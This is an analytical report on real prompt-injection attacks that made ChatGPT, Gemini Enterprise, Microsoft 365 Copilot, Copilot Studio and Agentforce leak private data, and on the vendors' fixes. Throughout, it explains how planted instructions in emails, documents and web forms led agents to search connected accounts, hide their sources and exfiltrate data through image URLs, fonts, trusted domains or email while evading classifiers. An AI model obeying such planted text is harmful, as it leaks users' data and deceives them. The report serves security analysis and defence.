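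Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on ChatGPT's connectors. Zenity presented it in August 2025 with other attacks under the same name, including one on an agent built in Copilot Studio. In the ChatGPT attack, the victim had connected ChatGPT to a Google Drive containing API keys, which work like passwords for programs. The attacker hid instructions in an ordinary-looking document by writing them in tiny white letters. When the victim uploaded the document and asked for a summary, ChatGPT followed the instructions and searched Google Drive for the keys. According to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, the attacker could succeed just by sharing a document with the victim.

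The attack sent the keys out in the web address of an image in ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of theft, so ChatGPT sent the address to a safety check before showing an image, which stopped Zenity's first attempt. But the check accepted images on Azure Blob, a storage service that Microsoft rents to anyone. Customers can see a log of every request for their files, including any extra text in the address. Zenity put a picture there and read the keys in its own log. The check had correctly identified the website as a reputable company's, but it couldn't detect that an attacker was renting the space.

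AllMind's *A Single Poisoned Document Could Leak ‘Secret’ Data Via ChatGPT*, a summary of Wired's reporting, notes that OpenAI has since acted against the specific technique. Zenity argues that the same attack would work on SharePoint, GitHub or any other application ChatGPT can connect to. That seems likely, since the planted text only has to name another place to search, but the published demonstration used Google Drive.

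GeminiJack, which Noma Security disclosed on 8 December 2025, required even less of the victim. The attacker could send an email or calendar invitation, or share a Google document, containing hidden instructions. These took effect only when an employee used Gemini Enterprise for an ordinary search on a related subject. Gemini then retrieved the attacker's text along with the genuine results and ran a further search for whatever the attacker wanted. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* gives emails from the sales department as an example. The search could cover anything the employee had permission to access in Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other parts of Google Workspace.

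The employee had no say in which stores the attacker could search. Noma explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* that the organisation chooses the data sources beforehand, and the system then has "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries". The access is therefore the same whatever the employee searches for.

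The data left through an image address again, but this time Noma met no obstacle. Its head of research, Sasi Levi, told TechNadu in *New AI-Native Threat* that Google didn't filter HTML, the code used in web pages, from Gemini's answers. When the employee's browser fetched the image, it sent the stolen text to the attacker's server. Noma extracted lengthy emails this way and didn't establish an upper limit on how much text it could take.

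Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media, or on 6 May, according to TechNadu. Google had resolved it by November. Google separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related product for building search systems, and changed how both work with the underlying index. Noma claims in its post that the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content. Levi told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details, so nobody outside the two companies can judge how far the claim holds. If Google had only blocked the image, a planted instruction could still direct Gemini's searches but would need another way to send the data out.

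Ticong (2025) writes in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* that the flaw affected millions of users. The other accounts describe a demonstration by researchers and report no theft from a real company. The OECD's AI incident monitor, in *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), classed the flaw as a hazard because it found no report of actual harm.

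### When data leaves from the vendor's servers

The Zenity and Noma attacks both needed the victim's device to fetch an image. A company might catch that request, for example with a gateway that inspects employees' web traffic. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, published in September 2025, describes an attack that worked without any such request from the victim's device. The attack targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that spends up to half an hour reading websites and connected data before it writes a report.

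The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, disguised as a message about a company restructuring, to a Gmail account that the victim had connected to ChatGPT. When the victim asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails, the agent read both this message and a genuine one from HR that contained an employee's name and address. It then used its browsing tool to open a URL on the attacker's server that included those details. The tool runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request didn't pass through the victim's device or the employer's network.

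Radware needed several attempts. The agent refused a plain request to send personal details to an outside address, and refused again when the request claimed the user had asked for this. Radware then found it easier to persuade the model than to get the suspicious request past the software that runs its tools. It succeeded by having the model encode the details first, so that the software received only an apparently meaningless string of characters. Radware reports that this worked every time in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. It also found no limit on which websites the agent could open, whereas ChatGPT at least checked the addresses of images.

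Radware tested only Gmail, and the email and the stolen details were in the same mailbox, so the experiment didn't cross from one store to another. Radware says the same method would work through Google Drive, SharePoint, Teams, HubSpot and other sources that Deep Research can read. Zenity had already used instructions in a planted document to make ChatGPT search Google Drive.

Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it on 3 September. According to Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, ChatGPT would from then on open only addresses it had received in full and refuse to add anything to them, so the agent could no longer write stolen words into an address.

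Radware then got around the fix by finding a way to send data without changing an address. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker supplies a set of complete addresses, and the agent conveys the data by choosing which ones to open. The attack again exposed data from connected accounts such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. It could also persist by storing instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. Radware reported the attack in September 2025 and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December, according to BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data*. Particle's *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI restricted which links from emails the agent may open. Both fixes limited how data could leave, but the agent still read strangers' emails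 alongside private ones.

Even an agent with no direct internet access may be able to leak data. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point, another security company, found a way to do this from the isolated environments where ChatGPT runs code for its users. These environments couldn't contact each other directly, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages and leave notes there for the others to read. In Check Point's test, the attacker got a victim's ChatGPT to follow instructions left in the service. ChatGPT fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session through the same service, while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has blocked this route.

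Researchers have found similar problems in Rovo, the assistant from Atlassian, which makes Jira and Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click attack that sent Jira tickets and Confluence documents to an attacker despite the organisation's restrictions on web search. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a separate flaw that let an attacker extract company data with a single crafted link. Atlassian fixed RovoBlast in August 2026.

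## How could one email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data?

In early 2025 an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. Aim Labs, the research arm of a company that sold protection for AI systems, found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructed the attack a few months later from public documents.

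Reddy and Gujral didn't reproduce the attack, so the technical details rest mainly on Aim's report. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and fixed it. Reddy and Gujral's paper is still useful because it explains what the attack assumed about the victim. Its table of defences is less reliable, because the two researchers refer to "our tests" but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

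Suppose the attacker sends an email to Dana, the timber buyer, whose mailbox Copilot can search. Microsoft had a classifier trained to recognise planted instructions and keep them from reaching the model. Aim got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Office mail often contains requests to collect figures or pass on details, and the classifier had to let those through. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections for training such a classifier.

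The email then had to turn up in a search. Copilot matches questions to passages by meaning, so a short message about one subject would surface for only a few questions. Aim therefore wrote a long message made up of passages presented as guides to everyday subjects, such as joining the company or taking leave, and repeated the instructions in each one. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering questions from retrieved documents. He reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but doesn't give a success rate.

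Say Dana asks Copilot how to apply for a leave of absence. Copilot retrieves the firm's leave policy and a passage from the attacker's email, and adds both to the model's input. Nothing at this step separated outside email from the firm's own documents, which Reddy and Gujral count as a failure to limit the software to the access it needs. The model follows the instructions in the attacker's passage, picking out the most sensitive information in its input and writing it into a web address on the attacker's server.

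That address still had to leave Dana's computer, and Microsoft had two controls to stop it. The first was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before users could click them. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that allows several ways of writing a link, but the filter recognised only the usual one. Aim instructed Copilot to use another, in which the address is written separately from the text that the reader sees. The attack then worked if the victim clicked the link. Markdown writes images in almost the same way as links, and the filter also missed images written in this form. Browsers fetch images automatically, so with an image the victim didn't have to click.

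The other control was a content security policy, which is a website's list of the places from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server wasn't on Copilot's list, so the browser blocked the image. But the list included Microsoft's SharePoint and Teams, and both ran services that fetched web addresses on request. The SharePoint service worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but the Teams service had no such condition. Dana's browser would request the image from Teams, and Teams would then contact the attacker's server with the stolen words in the address. The policy didn't prevent this because it applied only to requests made by the browser.

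Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have led Dana to the strange email. To prevent this, Aim's email asked Copilot never to refer to the message, supposedly for compliance reasons. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the model's input, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the user's files and messages. That is much less than everything Dana can open. The published instructions tell Copilot to select from material already in its input, not to search for more. A question about leave might therefore have exposed little, while one about next year's contract might have exposed the price ceiling. This limit may not have been hard to remove, because an earlier attack on Copilot, described below, did make it search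 for more.

### What "LLM scope violation" means

Aim calls the central step an LLM (large language model) scope violation. Ravia defines this as an attacker's instructions in untrusted input making the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He compares the email to a program that borrows a more privileged program's rights. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with the boundary between two passages in the same input.

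Ravia argues that security work needs such narrow terms. Programmers once spoke only of "buffer overflows", in which a program writes more data than a space in memory can hold. After they distinguished overflows in one region of memory, the stack, they could build a specific defence against them. Ravia hopes that naming scope violations will likewise lead to specific defences for AI systems. He mentions that Aim has already developed a product to stop these violations, but his report includes no test of it.

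The comparison with a stack overflow is less convincing than it looks. A program can detect an overflow because memory has fixed boundaries, but an assistant drafting Dana's reply to the sawmill has to use the outsider's email and her firm's contract together. This is a violation only if Dana hasn't consented to it, and the model has to guess how far her consent goes. The term also describes the model's use of the data rather than the leak itself, so it would still apply if Copilot had shown Dana her own price ceiling and sent nothing to anyone else.

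In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a short comment on Aim's report, Willison called the attack an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. That seems to describe the method better than Aim's term, which is a convenient name for the broken boundary but doesn't identify a new kind of flaw.

### Was it really zero-click?

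Dana had to ask Copilot something before the attack could work. Reddy and Gujral state this condition explicitly, assuming that the victim "will at least occasionally invoke Copilot" in the course of normal work. Ravia's claim that the attack didn't rely on any *specific* behaviour is consistent with this, since a wide range of ordinary questions could trigger it.

Microsoft's official severity score for EchoLeak doesn't count Dana's question as user participation. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard formula that combines ratings for things such as how hard an attack is and how much it exposes. One rating records whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part, and the record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft set it to "none". If Microsoft had counted Dana's question as taking part and left the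 other ratings alone, the score would have been 8.2, which is "high" instead of "critical".

The label is still worth keeping because the usual security training would not have helped Dana. Companies teach employees not to click on suspicious links or open unexpected attachments, but she made no mistake. She only used Copilot, which her employer had bought, as its maker intended. The label misleads only if readers take it to mean that the attacker could choose when the attack took effect.

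Aim's claim to have found the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application also needs qualifying. In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft assistant, could leak data through images that loaded without a click. Ravia acknowledges earlier attacks but says they needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or tightly restricted what the attacker could take. EchoLeak was new in combining a way to send data out automatically with an email that sat in a company mailbox until Copilot retrieved it to answer an unrelated question.

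### The score, the fix and the customers

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May, and Microsoft and Aim both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Microsoft therefore knew of a working attack for roughly four months while customers were using the product with their real mail.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5, or "high", instead of 9.3. The lower score is based on the assumption that the damage stays within the flawed component and the attacker can't alter anything. Both scores are for an attack that requires no account, no special skill or luck, and no help from the victim, and that would cause a serious loss of confidential data. The scores measure how bad an attack could be and don't show whether anyone carried one out.

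Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could repair it without customers installing anything. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the flaw and was publishing the notice only for transparency. The same arrangement meant that customers couldn't have protected themselves earlier, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. The advisory doesn't describe the repair, but Reddy and Gujral pass on reports that Copilot now strips the unusual links and embedded images from outside content, and that customers can restrict its use of external messages.

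The advisory's entry under "Exploited" is "No". Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, while The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that there was no evidence of malicious use. The second claim is weaker, because an attack designed to hide its source might leave little evidence. Microsoft ran the Teams service through which the stolen text would have passed, so it may have had records to check, but the advisory doesn't explain what Microsoft examined. Nobody has published an example of a real theft by this method.

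### Hidden characters and a fake login button

A year before EchoLeak, Rehberger made Copilot leak emails through a link that the victim had to click. *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how an instruction planted in an email or shared document made Copilot search for other messages, such as one containing a Slack login code. Copilot then wrote their contents into a link using characters that computers can read but screens don't display. The link looked short and harmless, but clicking it sent the hidden text to Rehberger's server.

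He first reported only the hidden characters, on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. In February he reported a complete attack that stole sales figures, and in March one that stole login codes. By July his attack no longer worked, and in August he published it with Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft never answered his request to explain the fix, but he noticed that Copilot had stopped displaying links. If that was the fix, EchoLeak showed within months that it covered only some ways of writing links.

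Another researcher, Adam Logue, found that the diagrams Copilot can draw from a text notation called Mermaid could also contain links. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes how he hid instructions in white text across several sheets of an Excel file. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the file, it instead fetched the user's recent emails, encoded them, and drew a diagram that looked like a login button. A user who believed she had to log in to see the summary would click it, sending the emails to Logue's server.

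Logue reported this in August 2025, three months after the EchoLeak fix, and Microsoft fixed it in late September. Microsoft made such diagrams non-interactive, according to a summary of Logue's post on daily.dev, a site for programmers. This closed the diagram route, since a picture with nothing to click can't hold a link. Logue received no reward because Microsoft's bounty programme didn't then cover Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has since added it, which gives researchers more reason to look for such flaws and report them privately.

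### Fonts that call home

Around the time Microsoft repaired the diagrams, it gave Copilot a new feature that could display small web pages inside a chat. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how Rehberger tested whether those pages could contact outside servers. Copilot removed images from the pages, but web pages can load many other things. He first tried a background picture set in the page's styles, but the content security policy blocked most addresses for that. He then tried a font. The policy was looser about fonts, so the browser requested one from his server, with the stolen text in the address.

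The pages opened as source code by default, and the browser fetched nothing until the user switched to the preview. Rehberger therefore added a request for Copilot to show the preview, and it did. In one demonstration, the victim opened a Word document that someone had shared with her and typed "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot searched her mailbox for a particular email and sent its contents out. Unlike in EchoLeak, she had to be working in the attacker's document, but she didn't have to click on anything in the answer.

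He also combined the font with Copilot's memory, which, like ChatGPT's, carries notes between conversations. A document that looked like a biography of Einstein added a note to that memory that made Copilot leak any password the user mentioned in later chats. Deleting the document would not have stopped the leaks, because the instruction was now in Copilot's notes. Microsoft had fixed the memory attack by 6 December 2025, but fixing the font route took from October until 5 March 2026.

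A few months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, using its search page, which accepts a question as part of a web address. An attacker could put instructions in place of the question and send the victim the link, which led to a genuine Microsoft website. When the victim clicked it, Copilot treated the instructions as the victim's own question, searched their mailbox and wrote what it found into the address of an image. Marking outside emails and documents as untrusted would not have stopped this, because the instructions were in the link.

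Copilot had a safeguard that turned web code in its answers into plain text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so it had already requested the image. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, whose image search would fetch any address it received. Varonis's published example took the subject line of an email, which can contain a login code, and the company argues that the attack could also reach calendars and indexed files.

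Microsoft called SearchLeak critical but gave it a severity score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). SearchLeak sent stolen data out in almost exactly the same way as EchoLeak.

These are only the attacks whose details researchers have published. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records another Copilot flaw, from October 2025, with the same 9.3 score and ratings as EchoLeak. Microsoft issued an advisory for another, CVE-2026-26129, in 2026. Neither record describes how an attack would work, so outsiders can't tell whether these flaws repeat a known weakness.

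### Reprompt affected a different Copilot

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for dozens of products, and press reports sometimes mix them up. Varonis' *Reprompt* (January 2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the free assistant for consumers. The attack used a question placed in a link, as SearchLeak later did. The victim only had to click the link once, whereas EchoLeak worked without a click when the victim asked Copilot a question.

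Copilot Personal checked web addresses for private information before opening them, but only on the first attempt. In the Reprompt attack, Varonis asked it to do everything twice, and the second request went through. The attacker's server could then send further instructions, each adapted to the last answer, even after the victim had closed the chat. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* reports that Microsoft had patched the flaw by 14 January 2026. The attack did not affect companies that used Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it isn't evidence that business data leaked.

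It did give an early sign of one, however. The same year, Varonis was surprised to find that the company version also ran instructions from a link, even though businesses expect stricter protection. In August, Varonis disclosed another one-click flaw in Copilot Personal, called CoSnitch. The United Nations University reports that neither Microsoft nor Varonis knew of anyone exploiting it before the patch.

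### What Microsoft closed and what came back

Microsoft fixed every route that these researchers reported, including hidden characters in links, clickable diagrams and fonts in previews. None of the researchers has published a way to reopen the route they reported. This gives companies that use Copilot some protection, because a criminal can't simply copy an attack from an old report.

The clearest recurring weakness was a trusted service that fetches outside web addresses on request. Teams did this in EchoLeak and Bing did it a year later in SearchLeak, and both were on Copilot's list of permitted sites. Removing them might break features that customers use, but the list can't stop data from leaving as long as any permitted service will contact any server it is asked to. Rehberger also found that the list differed between Word, SharePoint and Copilot's own chat page, and that some entries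 appeared to be test systems or additions by individual employees. He concluded that the policy was "not a reliable security boundary".

Filters that look for particular forms of content also failed repeatedly. One missed an unusual way of writing a link, another removed images but left fonts, and a third worked correctly but too late. The defenders had to anticipate every way a browser might contact a server, because an attacker needed only one that they had missed. Rehberger found one by asking Copilot to write a page that loaded something from outside in as many ways as it could.

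He believes Copilot still lacks a broader restriction that Google and OpenAI have adopted, which lets an assistant open an address on its own only if that address is already publicly known. Under this restriction, Copilot would not automatically open an address containing Dana's price ceiling. He cautions that an attacker could still get small amounts of data past it.

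## How could a public form make a business agent leak customer records?

To attack Microsoft 365 Copilot, Aim Labs had to get a stranger's email into the assistant's search results. An attacker who targets a sales or support agent can skip this step, because the agent is built to read strangers' messages. In 2025 and 2026, three security firms exploited this behavior in Salesforce's Agentforce and in agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

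### Why companies let strangers write to their agents

Suppose Dana's furniture firm has a form on its website for hotels that want to order chairs in bulk. The form asks for a name, a company, an email address and a description of what the visitor needs. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature stores each submission as a lead, the record of a possible customer. The lead goes into the firm's customer relationship management (CRM) system, which also holds the records of existing customers. The firm can't limit the form to people it knows because the form is meant to attract new customers.

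Salespeople often can't keep up with their leads. Salesforce reports that it left 100 million of its own unanswered over 25 years because it had too few staff. Its AI agents now follow up on leads on their own. An agent working through such a backlog reads a lot of text from strangers.

According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, outsiders can send text to agents built in Copilot Studio through web chat, Teams channels, email, SharePoint forms and an interface for other programs, and sign-in isn't mandatory. A company can require it, but a hotel manager with a question about chairs may not bother to create an account.

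To be of much use, such an agent also needs access to customer records and a way to reply, so its ordinary work meets all the conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Sometimes the attacker can talk to the agent directly. The security company Tenable (2025) built a test agent in Copilot Studio that took travel bookings. It gave other customers' payment card details to whoever asked, and a user could also make it change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. This was direct injection, and it worked because the agent could read and change records that the user could not. The cases below used indirect injection, through a form or an inbox.

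### ForcedLeak

On 25 September 2025, Noma Security, which also found GeminiJack, disclosed a flaw it named ForcedLeak, which could let an outsider steal data from Agentforce through a Web-to-Lead form. Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted in full on a forum as *ForcedLeak*, gives a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The score was initially 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

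Noma first looked for a form field with room for instructions. The fields for names, company and email address accepted only 40 to 80 characters, but the description field accepted 42,000, or roughly 7,000 words. Salesforce stored whatever the visitor typed there as part of the lead, and nothing further happened until an employee dealt with the lead.

In Noma's test, the employee asked Agentforce to check the lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the results. The lead's description contained some harmless questions, a request for the email addresses of the company's other leads, and finally an instruction to end the answer with an image whose web address included those email addresses. Agentforce looked up the leads and included the image in its answer. When the software tried to display the image, it sent the email addresses to Noma's server.

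The employee's wording made the attack easier. Noma chose it to look like a normal office request and also trigger the planted text. The employee had told Agentforce to answer the lead's questions, so the agent was following its user when it acted on them. Its mistake was to give one stranger information about all the other leads. A request to summarise the lead would have helped the attacker less, and Noma doesn't report whether the attack would have worked that way. Still, salespeople do ask for help answering enquiries, so the test wasn't contrived.

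Noma also asked the agent what colour red and yellow make, and it answered "orange". Noma took this as evidence that Agentforce lacked proper limits on what it would discuss. Such limits might have made the agent more predictable, but they would hardly have prevented the theft, because a sales agent is meant to answer questions about leads' email addresses.

The test extracted only email addresses. Noma warns that a real attacker might also have obtained sales plans, internal communications and records of years of dealings with customers, or moved on to other systems connected to Salesforce. Its report doesn't describe testing any of these, and what an attacker could reach at a particular company would depend on its agent's permissions.

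Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, who had written about EchoLeak, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of it aimed at Salesforce, and predicted more such flaws in popular agents. Willison (2025), who had also written about EchoLeak, called the flaw a "classic lethal trifecta image exfiltration bug" in *ForcedLeak*.

### A trusted address that anyone could buy

Salesforce, like Microsoft, had a content security policy, which would have blocked images from any server not on its list of permitted sites. Noma read through the list and found an expired domain with a name like one of Salesforce's own.

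Companies rent domain names, usually for a year or more at a time, and a name eventually goes back on sale if the holder stops paying. Noma bought this one for $5. A content security policy lists domain names, and browsers don't check who owns them, so they still let Salesforce's pages contact the domain after the sale. EchoLeak had needed a Microsoft service to pass the stolen text to the attacker, but here the attacker owned the allowed domain and could receive the data directly.

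Noma calls this discovery essential, arguing that the theft would have been impossible without a way round the policy. But the policy printed in its report also allowed images from any address under amazonaws.com, where Amazon's customers can store their own files, and from Cloudinary, an image-hosting company. Zenity had already got past ChatGPT's image check by renting space on a similar Microsoft service. Noma doesn't mention trying the same method against Agentforce, but it might well have worked. If so, Salesforce could not have solved the problem just by getting its old domain back.

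Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. From 8 September, Salesforce blocked its agents from using any outside web address that the customer's administrator had not approved. It also regained control of the expired domain. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce's products, published a spokesperson's statement that the patches stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses.

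### What the list of trusted addresses stops

The new rule covers every outside address that an agent generates or calls. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, the customer's Salesforce addresses work by default, and administrators must add any others their agents need, such as a feedback form or a supplier's help pages. If they forget one, the agent's link to it stops working.

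PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains how this works in the chat window of Salesforce's web application. Before the agent's answer appears, the software replaces each untrusted address with a note that it has removed one, so the browser has no image to request and the employee has no link to click. It also replaces addresses inside web code, including the background pictures and embedded pages that an attacker could use instead of an ordinary image. This is broader than the early Copilot filters, which looked for particular ways of writing a link. Salesforce has since built the rule into newer products. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators that Coworker removes addresses by default, so they have to add Google Drive, for example, before its links will work.

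Much of the protection now depends on which addresses administrators put on the list. Salesforce allows an entry to cover every address under a domain, but PromptArmor advises against this for sites where anyone can post or store material. Approval also applies across the customer's whole Salesforce system, not only to the agent that needed it. Entries can also go out of date. If Dana's firm approves the website of a small delivery company that closes two years later, a stranger may be able to buy the domain while it is still approved, as Noma did with another one. Salesforce can monitor its own domains, but it's less clear who would notice that the delivery company's domain had a new owner.

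Planted leads can also remain in the database after the repair. Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious text, since an instruction submitted in August could first reach the agent when an employee asked about that lead in December. The address rule would stop the agent from sending data out through an image, but the agent would still read the instruction.

The rule also doesn't cover an agent's tools. PromptArmor says tool calls need other protection, such as human approval. If an agent can send email, an attacker may be able to steal records that way without using a web address.

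### A customer-service agent that answered an attacker

Zenity Labs had demonstrated this with Copilot Studio before Noma found ForcedLeak. The demonstration is one of Zenity's AgentFlayer attacks, which also include the theft of API keys through ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, Zenity presented these attacks at Black Hat USA, a security conference.

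Zenity took its target from a promotional video Microsoft released in October 2024, which showed an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Clients sent requests to a shared inbox. The agent looked up each client's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the details, with no employee involved.

Zenity Labs built a simplified copy, an agent that started work whenever an email arrived from any sender. It could read a file that named the support representative for each account, look up records in Salesforce and send email. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, Zenity connected the agent to a Salesforce sandbox, a separate test environment.

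At first the attacker knew only the inbox's address. He emailed the agent instructions to reply with the names of its knowledge sources, and it did. In a second email, he asked for a list of its tools. The agent named its tools for reading Salesforce records and sending email, and an internal tool that Copilot Studio uses to search an agent's files. He had this inventory after two emails, while an attacker who breaks into an ordinary network may have to probe it for some time to learn what it contains.

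He then used the names in further instructions. According to Zenity Labs, one email got the agent to send him the whole file of account representatives. The file had only about ten rows, but Zenity estimates that an agent could send around 100 at a time. Another email made the agent send him dozens of customer records from Salesforce, as many as fitted in one message. Nobody at the fictional company had asked the agent anything or seen the exchange. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak worked only after an employee asked a question, whereas this attack started when the email arrived.

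Zenity's heading claims that the company's entire CRM was stolen, but its demonstration shows dozens of test records, and a real attacker would have had to repeat the request many times to empty a large database. Zenity also never attacked McKinsey's agent. It assumed from the promotional video that the original, too, accepted email from anyone, but McKinsey may have had restrictions that the video left out. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), whose author admits to being instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, still calls this one "sobering reading".

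Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March and issued a fix on 24 April. It classed the problem as critical and paid Zenity $8,000. The published emails stopped working after the fix. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from its tests that it consisted mainly of classifiers that detect planted instructions.

Zenity considers this fix inadequate because an attacker can express the same instruction in countless ways. It compares the fix to blocking one sample of a malicious program. It warns that injection remains possible, though it published no new email that got through. It advises companies to specify which senders can set off an agent. That would suit an inbox for a few known suppliers, but an inbox for new customers needs to accept mail from addresses the company has never seen.

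### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

On 24 November 2025, seven months after that fix, Capsule Security reported another way to make a Copilot Studio agent email customer data to an outsider. Capsule named this flaw ShareLeak and published the details in April 2026, together with those of PipeLeak, a similar flaw in Agentforce.

In ShareLeak, the attacker typed instructions into a SharePoint form, which companies can use to collect comments from the public. The agent read the submission and treated the instructions as its own. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), the planted text could trigger the agent's connected actions and send customer data to the attacker's email address.

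An article on longform.social reports that Microsoft's safety software flagged suspicious behaviour but the data was still sent out. Adversa AI likewise writes that the built-in prompt shield raised a warning without blocking the action. Zenity had argued that a classifier would miss new wordings. In Capsule's test, the classifier detected the new wording but the agent still sent the email, so a better classifier wouldn't have helped unless a warning also stopped the agent.

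Microsoft patched the flaw on its own servers on 15 January 2026, and customers didn't have to do anything. A week later, it published a record of the flaw as CVE-2026-21520, for which the official entry is MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The description reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) mentions only the exposure of sensitive information over a network, so a customer who read it in January could not have learned from it that public forms were the danger.

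Only Claw Times claims that this patch failed to prevent the theft. The other accounts describe a warning that failed to stop the attack, followed by a patch after Capsule's report, and STAR Labs lists an official fix and no known exploitation. Claw Times may have confused the patch with the warning. Microsoft hasn't published how the patch works, so outsiders can't judge whether it would stop a differently worded attack.

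STAR Labs' entry gives ShareLeak a score of 7.5, well below ForcedLeak's 9.4, even though ForcedLeak needed an employee to ask about the right lead and Microsoft rated ShareLeak as needing no user participation. ShareLeak's score is lower partly because it reflects the same assumptions about damage as the lower of EchoLeak's two scores. A company that fixed its agents in order of these scores could easily start with the wrong one.

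PipeLeak worked like ForcedLeak until the last step. An outsider put instructions in a public lead form, and an employee later asked Agentforce to review or process the lead. The agent then sent the data by email, so Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses did not block it.

Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", according to Claw Times, which cites VentureBeat. It also made agents ask a person for confirmation by default before they take actions by email. The statement gives little assurance about other scenarios. The confirmation step could stop a whole group of attacks, provided that the employee reads the message before approving it. She has just asked the agent to deal with the lead's enquiry, so an email to him may not seem odd, and she would have to notice that the draft contains other people's details.

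### The four cases compared

| Case | Who could write the text | Did an employee have to act? | Records reached | Exit route | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlayer, Copilot Studio (fixed April 2025) | Anyone who knew the inbox's address | No | A file of account representatives and dozens of Salesforce test records | Email from the agent | Probably classifiers that block planted instructions |
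| ForcedLeak, Agentforce (fixed September 2025) | Anyone who could fill in a public lead form | Yes, by asking the agent about the lead | Leads' email addresses | Image on a lapsed but still trusted domain | Regained the domain and blocked unapproved web addresses |
| ShareLeak, Copilot Studio (fixed January 2026) | Anyone who could fill in a public SharePoint form | No, by Microsoft's rating | Customer data available to the agent | Email from the agent | Patched its servers without publishing details |
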